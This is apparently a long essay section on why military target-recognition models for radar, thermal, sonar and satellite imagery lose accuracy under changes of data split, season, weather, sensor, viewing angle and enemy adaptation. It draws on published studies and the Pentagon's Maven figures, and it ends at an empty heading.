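A foundation model is a large network first trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. *SARATR-X* (2024) describes one for radar, which learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 images from 14 public datasets. One might expect such a model to rely more on the vehicles in an image than a network first trained on photographs would.

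Shaya found that SARATR-X scored higher than ConvNeXt when the vehicle was blanked out, with 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. The two models were almost level on full images, so the difference would not have shown up in the usual test score. In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% on targets alone. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images may teach a model a great deal about the texture of the ground, but did not test this.

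The MSTAR comparison is not entirely fair, because the 14 datasets included all the MSTAR images, so SARATR-X had already seen the test images, though without their labels. The ATRNet-STAR result doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion. Still, Shaya tested only one foundation model with one training method, and had to enlarge the images to fit it. The comparison did not include a successor, *SARATR-X-v2* (2026). The scores in new scenes are weaker evidence about which network is better, since Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt.

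Shaya recommends publishing background-only and target-only scores beside every accuracy figure. This takes two extra training runs, which is little work compared with flying a radar over 40 vehicles.

### Near-copies in training and test data

Some of the 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR may come from a related fault in how the images were divided. Each time the radar recorded a vehicle, it produced four images with different polarisations (orientations of the radio waves it sent and received), all showing the same vehicle on the same ground from the same angle. The standard test assigns 30% of images to the test set at random, so the chance that the other three images from the same recording are also in the test set is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The other 97% of test images have at least one near-copy in the official training set. Shaya trained on only some of that set, which would reduce the 97% to about 65%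 if the selection was random.

A network can score well on such a test by memorising individual images. The same problem arises when developers randomly split radar images of one tank taken a few degrees apart, or frames from a single drone flight, between training and test sets. The scene-change test largely avoids this because no scene appears in both sets.

*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded work, measured this effect in underwater sound. Its networks had to tell cargo ships, tankers, tugs and passenger ships apart using recordings from underwater microphones off Canada's Pacific coast. Each ship has a distinctive sound, so a network trained on recordings of a particular tanker can recognise that ship without learning what tankers have in common.

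The researchers compared random splits with splits that kept all of a ship's recordings in either the training set or the test set. On DeepShip, a popular dataset with 265 ships, accuracy fell from 71% to 59% when no ship appeared in both sets. On VTUAD, where the random split scatters one-second clips across both sets, it fell from 89% to 42%. The VTUAD result probably exaggerates the effect of memorisation, because that version of the dataset contains only five tankers, and keeping some for testing leaves very few for training. On the researchers' own dataset, which has thousands of ships, the same network's accuracy fell from 83% to 67%.

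Random splits can also mislead developers who are choosing between networks. With one method of preparing the sound, the ViT network beat the Swin network by five percentage points on the random split. When the researchers split the data so that no ship was in both the training and test sets, the two were level at about 62%, because ViT's advantage had come from recognising ships it had been trained on.

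Keeping each recording whole does not solve the problem if the same ship was recorded twice. In *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025), two networks scored higher on DeepShip when whole recordings were split at random than when they were split by date. Hashemi and colleagues therefore group recordings by ship and background noise by day. They also want every dataset to come with a published split. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) found that almost no earlier work in the field had disclosed how it split its data.

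Recording more ships also helped more than recording the same ships for longer. Doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about one point. If the same holds for tanks, a test range with a fixed amount of flying time would do better to record ten T-72s briefly than one T-72 from every angle.

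## Terrain, season, weather and light

In the ATRNet-STAR tests, networks lost most of their accuracy in new scenes even when their input included little of the background, partly because terrain and weather also change how the vehicle itself looks. Most such changes are covariate shift, because the image changes but the correct label does not, as when a T-72 is under snow. The effects differ by sensor. For example, fog that ruins a photograph may barely alter a radar image.

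### What each sensor records

An ordinary camera records reflected light, so a dark green tank stands out against fresh snow, but snow that settles on the tank hides it. Trees that conceal a vehicle in June may leave it exposed in January. A low sun casts long shadows, which outline a vehicle in the open but cover one parked beside a wood. Dust raised by a moving column shows that something is there but hides most of the vehicles.

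Haze scatters light and lays a pale veil over the scene. An object's contrast with its surroundings falls exponentially with distance d:

C(d) = C(0) × e^(−βd),

where β depends on how thick the haze is. If visibility is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, β is about 3.9 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of five kilometres, a truck one kilometre away keeps 46% of its contrast and a truck three kilometres away keeps less than 10%. A test image labelled "hazy" is therefore hard to interpret without the distance to the target.

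A thermal camera records the heat that objects emit, so it works in the dark, but it needs a temperature difference between the vehicle and the ground. A thin metal body typically gets hotter than soil in sunshine and colder on a clear night. Twice a day the two reach the same temperature, and a parked vehicle with a cold engine almost disappears from the image. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* that a vehicle's thermal appearance also depends on its engine, its materials and the earlier weather, much of which a colour photograph doesn't show.

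The seasons can also reverse thermal contrast. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká, 2025) reports ground temperatures at a site in Kansas of −10.9°C after sunrise in January and 34.4°C before sunset in May. On a camera that shows heat as white, a jacket with a surface temperature of 25°C would be bright against the January ground and dark against the May ground.

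Radar works through cloud, but the ground and plants still affect the image. Wet soil reflects radar more strongly than dry soil, so rain can reduce the contrast between a vehicle and the field around it. At MSTAR's wavelength of three centimetres, leaves and twigs scatter much of the signal before it reaches a vehicle under trees.

Tall objects cause a further problem called layover. Radar places each echo according to its distance from the aircraft, and the top of a tree can be closer than its base, so the image shows the top displaced towards the aircraft. On flat ground the displacement is the tree's height times the tangent of the depression angle. For a ten-metre tree it is 2.7 metres at 15 degrees and 10 metres at 45 degrees. The tree also casts a radar shadow on its far side, which is 37 metres long at 15 degrees and 10 metres at 45 degrees. A steeper view exposes more ground behind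 the trees but puts more treetop echoes over the ground in front of them.

Mine hunters often use side-scan sonar, which sends sound sideways across the seabed. A mine on flat sand returns a bright echo with a shadow behind it. Early classifiers relied partly on this pattern, according to *Mine-JEPA* (2026). Sand ripples also produce rows of echoes and shadows, and rocks can resemble mines. In soft mud, a mine may sink until it casts no shadow.

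### A Danish harbour through the seasons

The most detailed public measurements of seasonal change come from a thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) trained two detectors to find people in the camera's February images, then tested them on images from January, April and August. The camera never moved, so the sensor, place and angle stayed the same.

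The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. For each class, mAP averages a detector's precision over the detection rates it reaches as the confidence threshold changes, and it then averages the results across classes. Here a detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The first two training sets for each detector contain 100 images, and the third adds 100 more from one week in March.

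| Detector | Training images | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Coldest day of February | 0.801 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| YOLOv5 | Whole of February | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5 | February and March | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Faster R-CNN | Coldest day of February | 0.676 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| Faster R-CNN | Whole of February | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Faster R-CNN | February and March | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

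Both detectors lost a large part of their January score by April. This is covariate shift, because the inputs changed but what counts as a person did not, though the paper calls it "concept drift".

Temperature alone does not explain the loss. Scores were similarly low in April and August, although April was on average only five degrees warmer than February and August was 17 degrees warmer. April was also very humid. Of the weather measurements, temperature and humidity correlated most strongly with the detectors' scores, but each accounted for only about 7% of the variation in YOLOv5's scores between images. Rain had no significant correlation with the scores, but most of the months had very little of it, so the test could easily have missed the effect of a downpour.

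Adding training images from March improved the detectors, but spreading the 100 February images over the whole month did not. With the March images, YOLOv5's April score rose from 0.486 to 0.664. Some of this gain probably came from having twice as many images, because the January score also rose, though by less than half as much. The result suggests that a force with limited flying time would do better to make a few flights in each season than many in one.

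A later competition on an enlarged version of the data, ChaLearn's *2022 Seasons in Drift Challenge at ECCV* (2022), shows how a test in one season can mislead a buyer. Entrants trained their models on data from a single cold day, and the organisers scored them month by month. Two entries were practically level in January, at 0.305 and 0.306, but in September the first did much better, scoring 0.296 to the second's 0.142.

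Newer detectors have not removed the seasonal pattern. Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues (2025), in *LTDv2*, extended the dataset again and added temperature, humidity and solar radiation readings to each clip. Zaben and Islam (2026), in *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, trained a more recent YOLO model on it, with brightness changes meant to imitate thermal drift. The model scored 0.610 in February, its best month, and 0.438 in April. The data come from the same harbour, so this is not independent evidence that April is difficult elsewhere. The organisers of a 2026 competition on the data also scored each month separately, and Johansen, Parola and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge*, found that detectors failed in different ways in different months.

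Comparable military data is scarce. *YOLOatr* (2025) attributes the lack of large labelled thermal datasets of military objects to confidentiality. Tanks will also lose contrast when they are as warm as the ground, but at different hours from people on a quay. A hot engine may also keep them visible. The size of the drop in Aalborg is therefore a poor estimate of the drop for tanks.

### New places from the air and under water

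Moving to a new place usually changes several conditions at once. Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a vehicle detector on infrared drone images from three public datasets and tested it on two others. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 50.8 out of 100 on Kust4K, which looks much like the training data, and 25.6 on VTUAV. The VTUAV drones flew only 5 to 20 metres above the ground, so the lower score reflects the viewpoint as well as the surroundings.

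The researchers then used a generative model to turn colour photographs from each new dataset into artificial infrared images, which they added to the training data. The scores rose to 60.1 and 38.4. The real infrared test images had not changed, so part of the original loss must have come from a lack of suitable training data rather than poor test images. Training on real infrared images from the new datasets still worked better.

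The way Eker and colleagues prepared the data may have made the test easier. They had to align each infrared image with a colour photograph, and they discarded pairs that a program could not match reliably, most often those with a dark colour photograph. The remaining images therefore under-represent night, when a force most needs a thermal camera.

Even images from one satellite can differ because of place, season or cloud, as *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) notes. If all the forest images in a test come from summer and all the desert images from winter, testers cannot tell whether a difference in scores is due to terrain or season. To measure the effect of geography, they need to hold out whole regions and compare them in the same season.

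*BenthicDINO* (2026) tests sonar models across sites, though on shipwrecks instead of mines. The benchmark covers 28 wreck sites in Lake Huron. The researchers scored how well each model outlined the wrecks at 13 test sites, then averaged the scores with each site counting equally, so a large wreck with many images could not dominate the result. A model first trained only on images of natural seabed, recorded with a different sonar, did better than models trained in the usual way on the benchmark's labelled images.

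This suggests that training on many seabeds helps a model recognise objects that do not belong there. The result is weak evidence about mines, which are much smaller than ships and easier to confuse with rocks. The number of sonar images also overstates the sample size, because they all come from 13 sites in one lake. If only three of those sites were rocky, the estimate for rocky seabeds would depend on just those three.

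### The Pentagon's figures for Maven

The best-known military data on AI performance in bad weather are the Pentagon's scores for Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. Other publications have repeated the scores with different wording.

York wrote in April 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time using various types of imagery, while Maven was closer to 60%, and closer to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, refers to "objects" instead of tanks and says the figures come from tests. It adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere, but does not say by how much. Two years after York, Air Force Times also wrote "objects", and reported a rate below 30% in "adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility".

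These differences matter because a 60% score on tanks is weak evidence of performance on trucks or radar vehicles, and a 30% score in snow is weak evidence of performance in fog. York's version is probably closer to the original, because writers who repeat a figure are more likely to turn "tank" into "object" and "snow" into "bad weather" than the reverse. The safest reading is that Maven identified tanks about 60% of the time overall and about 30% of the time in snow. The broader claim about adverse conditions may be true, but these figures are not enough to establish it.

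None of the three accounts gives the number of images, how the testers chose them, which sensors recorded them or how many false alarms Maven raised. The 60% may or may not include the snowy images. If it does, and a fifth of the images were snowy, Maven scored (60 − 0.2 × 30)/0.8 = 67.5% on the rest.

The biggest omission is the analysts' score in snow. Their 84% appears to be an overall figure, so comparing it with Maven's 30% in snow exaggerates the gap if snow also makes tanks harder for people to identify. Without that score, outsiders cannot tell whether most of Maven's drop was due to the model or to the images being harder to read.

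### Conditions that combine

A model may cope with snow, a low sun and a steep viewing angle separately but fail when they occur together. Suppose it can find a truck by the colour of its roof, by its sides or by its shadow. If each clue works 80% of the time, independently of the others, and one is enough, the model finds 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of the trucks.

Snow on the roof removes the first clue, a view from directly overhead removes the second, and a low sun removes the third if the truck is parked in the shade of a wood. Each condition alone lowers the detection rate only to 96%, so a tester who tried them separately would conclude that the model was robust. When all three occur together, the detection rate falls to zero. A real model would have other clues to use, but it can fail in the same way if different conditions remove the clues that normally substitute for one another.

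Gallagher and colleagues found that the effect of time of day on landmine detection depended on the season. They laid 21 inert landmines on the ground in Kansas and photographed them from a drone with colour and thermal cameras, in January and May, after sunrise, at noon and before sunset. They then blended the colour and thermal images in different proportions. Of the six combinations of month and time of day, noon in January gave the best result for plastic anti-tank mines, with an mAP of 76.2%, and noon in May gave the worst, with 51.2%. A team that tested only in January might therefore have recommended looking for these mines at noon all year.

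The lower scores in May more likely came from weaker contrast between the mines and the warm ground than from unfamiliar images. Equal numbers of the models had trained only on May images and only on January images, and the May collection was about five times larger. If weak contrast was the cause, flying at another hour would help more than adding training images from May. The exact figures are uncertain, because Gallagher and colleagues had only about 20 original photographs for each condition.

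Testers can rarely test every combination of terrain, season, weather and light, but they can start with the combinations that occur in the area where the system is meant to operate. In a northern winter, for example, snow usually coincides with a low sun, so testing on snow under a high sun would be unrepresentative.

### Artificial weather

Adding bad weather to clear images costs developers much less than waiting for the real thing. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tests infrared detectors on images with added noise and altered brightness, at several levels of severity. Because the scene stays the same, any drop in the score must come from the alteration, which makes artificial weather very useful for finding weaknesses. A model that fails in thin artificial haze will probably fail in real haze too.

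A pass on images with simulated weather is much less informative than a failure, because simple methods do not reproduce the weather's real effects. In real fog with a visibility of one kilometre, a truck 200 metres away keeps 46% of its contrast, while one 800 metres away keeps 4%. A program that adds the same grey haze to the whole picture makes the distant truck far too easy to find. A better program can adjust the haze for the distance to each point, but a photograph taken in sunshine will still show sharp shadows that would not exist in fog, a dry road and vehicles with their headlights off, and there will be no water on the lens.

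Thermal images are even harder to alter correctly. Fog weakens the radiation before it reaches the camera, but a cloudy night beforehand will also have changed the temperatures of the vehicle and the ground. Adding random noise to the image reproduces neither effect. Nikolov and colleagues likewise caution that simulated shifts do not always match real ones.

Generative models can produce richer scenes, though their users often specify the weather only in words. The instructions in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) include dust storms, fog, snow-covered areas and "thermal imaging effects". Such pictures can add useful variety to training data, but a score on them cannot be linked to any particular weather, because "fog" does not specify a visibility in metres and a thermal effect added to a picture of a tank does not measure the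 tank's temperature.

A small set of real bad-weather images would show how far to trust the artificial ones. Testers could park vehicles at known distances, photograph them on a clear day and again in fog, and record the visibility each time. They would then add artificial fog of the same density to the clear images. If the model's detection rate fell from 90% on the clear images to 70% in artificial fog and 45% in real fog, the artificial test would have missed more than half of the drop.

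## Changes of sensor, platform and viewing angle

A force chooses its sensors and has some control over where they fly, but changing either can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well at first, when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken by one sensor at an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but 90% confident in its answers.

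Simpson blamed the training data. He was probably right, but the test does not show which change caused the poor result, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. The number of missiles alone could have had a large effect. A program that had learned to report one missile per image would find only 25% of the missiles in images with four, even if the new sensor and angle caused no errors. Simpson did not say how many images the test used, or whether the reported 25% was a share of the missiles or of the program's reports.

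Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that models become brittle when too much of their training data comes from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can fix this by filming more pedestrians from more angles, but it is much harder to get footage of a Russian air-defence missile from every side.

### What reaches the model

The detail in an image depends on how much ground each pixel covers. A seven-metre truck spans 70 pixels if each covers 10 centimetres, but 14 if each covers 50 centimetres. If a drone doubles its altitude without zooming in, each pixel covers twice the distance and the truck fills a quarter as many pixels.

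Resolution can also change after the drone has taken the picture. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilian case from Florida after Hurricane Helene in 2024. A drone team with a poor wireless connection shrank its images before sending them, so that each pixel covered about 25 centimetres, compared with 1.65 centimetres in images from another flight by the same type of drone. A model then labelled the damage to each building from the shrunken images. When the researchers later ran it on the full-resolution images, 82.6% of the labels changed, apparently on 38 of 46 buildings. This figure measures disagreement between the two sets of labels, not error, but the researchers had already judged the first set invalid and withheld it. A military drone on a crowded or jammed radio link may also have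 to send smaller or more compressed images, and a test on the full-quality recordings stored on board would not reveal the effect.

A coarse image can cause errors because it lacks information or because the model has not trained on images like it. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) measured only the effect of lost information, by training a new ship detector for every level of image quality and testing it at the same level. Doubling the pixel size of satellite images from one metre to two lowered average precision by 6.7 percentage points for one detector and 5.0 for another. Moderate blur or noise had irregular effects, and severe blur combined with severe noise did the most damage. The researchers trained each detector only once per setting, so some small differences may be due to chance. The hurricane model, by contrast, had trained on much sharper images than it received, so training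 it on coarse ones might have recovered some of the lost performance.

A change of spectral band can also lower a model's score. *GO* (2025) tested models that divide outdoor scenes into regions, scoring them by how well their regions overlapped with the labelled ones. One model trained on colour images scored 0.78 on colour images and 0.53 on thermal ones. After training on both, it scored 0.75 and 0.68. Even the label "infrared" is too broad, because mid-wave cameras record a lot of reflected sunlight by day, while long-wave cameras record mostly the heat that objects emit.

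Altitude and angle can have much larger effects. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) collects published comparisons of the same methods under easier and harder conditions, such as low and high altitude. Accuracy was lower under the harder conditions in 315 of 318 evaluations. On one drone benchmark, the median detector kept only 27% of its low-altitude score at high altitude, and 37% of its side-view score when looking from above. These comparisons do not show how much of the drop occurred because the images were harder to read and how much because they were unlike the training data.

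*More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) found that object detectors did better on drone images taken from straight above than on those taken at a shallow angle of 30 degrees, probably because objects hid each other less. Testers therefore cannot assume they know which angle is harder.

### Two infrared cameras at the same sites

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, compares two long-wave infrared cameras that filmed the same drone flights. The researchers trained one detector per camera on recordings from a harbour and tested each detector on both cameras' recordings from a university campus. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), here with a required overlap of a quarter instead of half.

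| Camera used for training | Tested on FLIR camera | Tested on InfraTec camera |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR | 0.625 | 0.459 |
| InfraTec | 0.614 | 0.690 |

The detector trained on FLIR images did much worse on InfraTec images than one trained on InfraTec images. On FLIR images, the InfraTec-trained detector did almost as well as the FLIR-trained one. Testing in only one direction would therefore give a misleading idea of how well detectors transfer between these cameras. The InfraTec camera's higher resolution might explain the difference, but the cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view.

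A camera's software also affects the image. A thermal sensor typically measures thousands of levels of brightness, which software reduces to 256 shades of grey, often adjusting the contrast for every frame. If something hot enters the picture, the rest of the scene can suddenly look darker. In one FLIR recording, the detector lost a drone after an abrupt change in contrast, although the drone was still visible. In another dataset, the detector mistook characters printed on the screen for drones.

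Detectors trained on greyscale thermal images scored below 0.1 on a dataset showing heat in artificial colours. That dataset was also filmed from the air, so the colours may not be the only cause of the low scores. Still, a force that updates a camera's software may need to retest its model even if the hardware stays the same.

A better model would probably not have made up for unsuitable training images. On the largest dataset, seven versions of the detector, all trained on the same images, scored between 0.648 and 0.759. A single version scored from 0.131 to 0.747, depending on which of five collections it was trained on.

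### Satellite photographs taken at a slant

The best evidence on viewing angle alone comes from an older study of optical satellite images, *SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019). It used 27 views of the same part of Atlanta that a satellite took within five minutes, so the buildings, season and position of the sun were practically the same in every view. The researchers trained a model to outline buildings and scored it with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Angles in the table are measured from the vertical.

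| Test images | Trained on views up to 25° | Trained on all angles | Trained on the test group's angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 25° to 40° | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 40° and over | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The model trained only on near-vertical views almost completely failed on the most slanted ones, with its score falling from 0.59 to 0.04. Training on slanted views raised the score to 0.27. Unfamiliarity therefore explains about 0.23 of the 0.55 lost, and the rest is probably because slanted views are harder to interpret.

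Slanted satellite images also have a lower resolution, so the researchers reduced all the images to the lowest resolution in the set and trained the model again. Its average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.41, so resolution was not the main cause. But the scoring may exaggerate the effect of the angle. The labels mark where each building stands on the ground, while its roof appears shifted to one side in a slanted view. A model could find the building and still be marked wrong for outlining it in the wrong place.

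Slanted views are common when someone needs an image quickly. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, the first public high-resolution, cloud-free satellite image of San Juan was taken almost 52 degrees from the vertical. A commander who wants to know today whether a launcher has moved may have to accept a similar angle.

### Why radar is especially sensitive

The shape of a vehicle in a radar image depends strongly on the depression angle. As with a tree, a steeper view shortens the vehicle's shadow and increases its layover, the displacement of its top towards the radar. For a truck three metres high on flat ground, this gives:

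| Depression angle | Shadow length | Displacement of the top |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 11.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 30° | 5.2 m | 1.7 m |
| 45° | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 60° | 1.7 m | 5.2 m |

A small change of angle can also remove some of a vehicle's brightest points and create others. A flat steel panel two metres wide reflects a three-centimetre radar wave straight back only if it faces the radar almost exactly, and turning it by half a degree removes most of the echo. Two surfaces that meet at a right angle can return a strong echo over many degrees, but the echo weakens if something blocks one of them. Training images therefore need to cover the angles in fine steps, as Camus and colleagues note, particularly in azimuth, the horizontal viewing angle.

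A change of radar can also reduce accuracy. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) reports that detectors lose accuracy when they move to either a coarser or a finer resolution. Finer resolution can cause errors because what appeared as one bright patch during training may become several separate points.

### Distance to the nearest training angle

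Shaya measured the effect of depression angle on ATRNet-STAR, the Chinese radar dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three of the dataset's four angles, and tested each network at the angles left out. Every network had 230 images per vehicle type, however many angles it trained on. The images were divided equally among the training angles, with a tenth held back for validation. Each result is an average over three runs.

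The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained at a single angle. Where the training and test angles match, the figure comes from the validation images.

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | 89.2 | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 82.8 |

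Across all 14 combinations, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

With the total number of images fixed, training at more angles did not help. With a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy averaged 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Having training angles on both sides of the test angle made little difference. When tested at 45 degrees, a network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0%, and one trained at both 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3%. Training at 15 and 30 degrees gave only 63.9%, probably because half the images came from 15 degrees, the less useful angle. A programme that can collect a full set of images at every angle might well benefit from the extra angles, but Shaya did not test this.

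The results also differ widely between angles, which the averages do not show. Going from 45 to 60 degrees left the network with 41.6%, while going from 45 to 15 degrees left it with 47.4%, even though the change in angle was twice as large. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the brightest points all change fastest at steep angles, but did not test this. On flat ground, layover does change fastest at steep angles, but shadow length changes fastest at shallow ones. Layover and the bright points are therefore better candidates than shadows for explaining why 60 degrees is so difficult.

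Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with more data when they published the dataset. They trained ConvNeXt, the same type of network Shaya used, on more than 22,000 images taken at 15 degrees, or over 500 per vehicle type. It scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 degrees and 21.3% at 60 degrees. Judging by Shaya's results, the extra images seem to have helped at 30 degrees but not at 60. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their networks differently, but it suggests that adding training images from one angle helps little when the test angle is very different.

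### Angle compared with band and polarisation

Liu and colleagues also varied the azimuth, the wavelength band and the polarisation. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ConvNeXt and for the radar foundation model SARATR-X.

| Difference between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Band: X in training, Ku in test | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation: one in training, three others in test | 83.1 | 84.6 |
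| Depression angle: 15° in training, 30° to 60° in test | 43.1 | 39.9 |
| Azimuth: 0° to 60° in training, all others in test | 21.1 | 26.4 |

Changing the angle lowered scores far more than changing the band or polarisation. The azimuth result is the worst in the table, but the test was extreme because the networks had trained only on angles from 0 to 60 degrees, a sixth of the directions around each vehicle. ConvNeXt scored 36.6% between 300 and 360 degrees and 26.2% between 60 and 120 degrees, although both ranges border the training range. The first range may have been easier because the left and right sides of most vehicles are nearly mirror images.

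The small losses from changing band and polarisation do not show that a force can safely replace one radar with another. The X-band and Ku-band wavelengths were about 3.1 and 2.1 centimetres, and both radars had the same bandwidth and flew on the same kind of drone. The networks saw the same vehicles, scenes and angles in training and testing. A satellite radar would also differ in resolution, noise and processing. Liu and colleagues collected a few satellite images to study this, but have not yet published the results.

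Some networks also use the phase of the radar wave, which is the point in its cycle at which the echo arrives. These networks performed less well with a new band or polarisation. One of them, LDSF, scored 60.9% on the band test and 55.1% on the polarisation test, but in new scenes it scored 29.7%, against 16.5% for ConvNeXt. A buyer who expects to move the same radar to new terrain might therefore prefer a different network from a buyer who expects to replace the radar.

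### A library with missing vehicles

A force is much more likely to have a full set of images for its own vehicles and a partial set for the enemy's than to have no images of any vehicle at a given angle. Shaya simulated this by giving 30 of the 40 types training images at two angles, one of them the test angle. The other ten types had the same total number of images, but none at the test angle. Shaya ran the experiment four times, each time with a different ten types lacking the test angle, so that every type lacked it once.

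| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy when all types lack the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types | Accuracy on the other 30 types | Images of missing types given one of the other 30 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Adding training images of other vehicles at the test angle made the network worse at recognising the vehicles that had none. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on these vehicles fell from 22.4% to 9.0%. The network labelled 89.5% of their images as a vehicle it had seen at that angle, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the network learns to associate the look of a 60-degree image with the 30 vehicle types it has seen at 60 degrees.

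An average over all 40 types would hide the problem. If the types are equally common, overall accuracy at 60 degrees is 0.75 × 68.6% + 0.25 × 9.0% = 53.7%, up from 22.4%, so a developer would reasonably conclude that the new images had helped. But if the 30 types were a force's own vehicles and the other ten were the enemy's, the network would label about nine in ten images of enemy vehicles as friendly.

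The experiment used civilian vehicles and only three pairs of angles, and the network had to choose one of the 40 names. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but the published results include no confidence scores, so it is unclear how many of these errors a confidence threshold would catch.

### Sending unfamiliar angles to an analyst

An aircraft's altitude and radar direction are usually known, so software can calculate the depression angle before the model runs. Shaya proposes comparing this angle with those of the training images for each vehicle type and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The gap for a vehicle type is the smallest |θ − a|, where θ is the image's depression angle and a is any angle at which there are training images of that type.

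The software has to check every type that might be present, including those the model did not name. Suppose the model sees an enemy launcher at 60 degrees and labels it a friendly truck. The library contains the truck at 60 degrees but the launcher only at 15 degrees. A check on the truck alone would find a gap of zero and miss the error, which is the kind that the partial-library experiment produced.

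Checking every type can make a lot of work. In the experiment, ten types lacked images at 60 degrees, so a strict version of the rule would send every 60-degree image to an analyst. A force could relax the rule where intelligence rules out the missing types, or let the software name the vehicle while listing the types it was not trained on at that angle.

The rule works less well for azimuth, because the radar does not measure which way the vehicle is facing. Software can estimate the heading from the image, but the estimate may swap front and back. Slopes also change the effective viewing angle, so a vehicle parked on a hillside that tilts 10 degrees towards the radar is viewed as if from an angle 10 degrees steeper.

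Developers can also use flight data in training. Angelidis and colleagues cite a method that used altitude, viewing angle and weather to help a drone detector learn features that do not depend on them. The method raised average precision by 11.5 points for front views but only 1.9 points at high altitude, possibly because the model cannot recover details that the camera did not record.

A simple check of sensor and angle would have flagged the images in Simpson's test before the program processed them, since the testers knew that both had changed. The right limit for smaller changes is less clear. Networks score about 99% on MSTAR when the training and test angles differ by two degrees, and average 57% on ATRNet-STAR when they differ by 15. Testers cannot set a limit from these results, because the datasets contain different vehicles and backgrounds and ATRNet-STAR has no angles in between.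 They would need images of the same vehicles at smaller steps, such as every three degrees.

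## Enemies who adapt and test sets that go stale

Weather and terrain alter images regardless of which model a force uses, but an enemy notices which of its vehicles it is losing and changes what it does. A force can calculate the angle at which its radar views a vehicle, but it gets no notice when the enemy has found a new way to hide that vehicle.

Enemy adaptation and retraining create a loop. A military force deploys a model that finds vehicles parked in the open. The enemy loses some of them, and the remaining crews park under trees or hang nets. New images look less like the training data, so the model finds fewer vehicles. The force retrains it on the new images, and the crews look for another way to hide.

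A model's detection rate can fall even if the enemy doesn't understand how the model works. Suppose 100 vehicles have nets and 100 do not, and a model finds 80% of the bare vehicles and 30% of the netted ones, or 55% overall. If the force destroys every vehicle it finds, 20 bare and 70 netted vehicles remain. The same model will find 16 of the remaining bare vehicles and 21 of the netted ones, or 41% overall. Its detection rate has fallen by 14 percentage points although no crew has changed anything. If the surviving crews then copy what worked and all use nets, the rate falls to 30%.

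A change in the weather can raise or lower a model's score, and last winter's images will be useful again next winter. Enemy adaptation mostly lowers scores, because crews keep the changes that help them survive. Tests on past data therefore tend to overstate how well a model will do.

### Predictions that change what they predict

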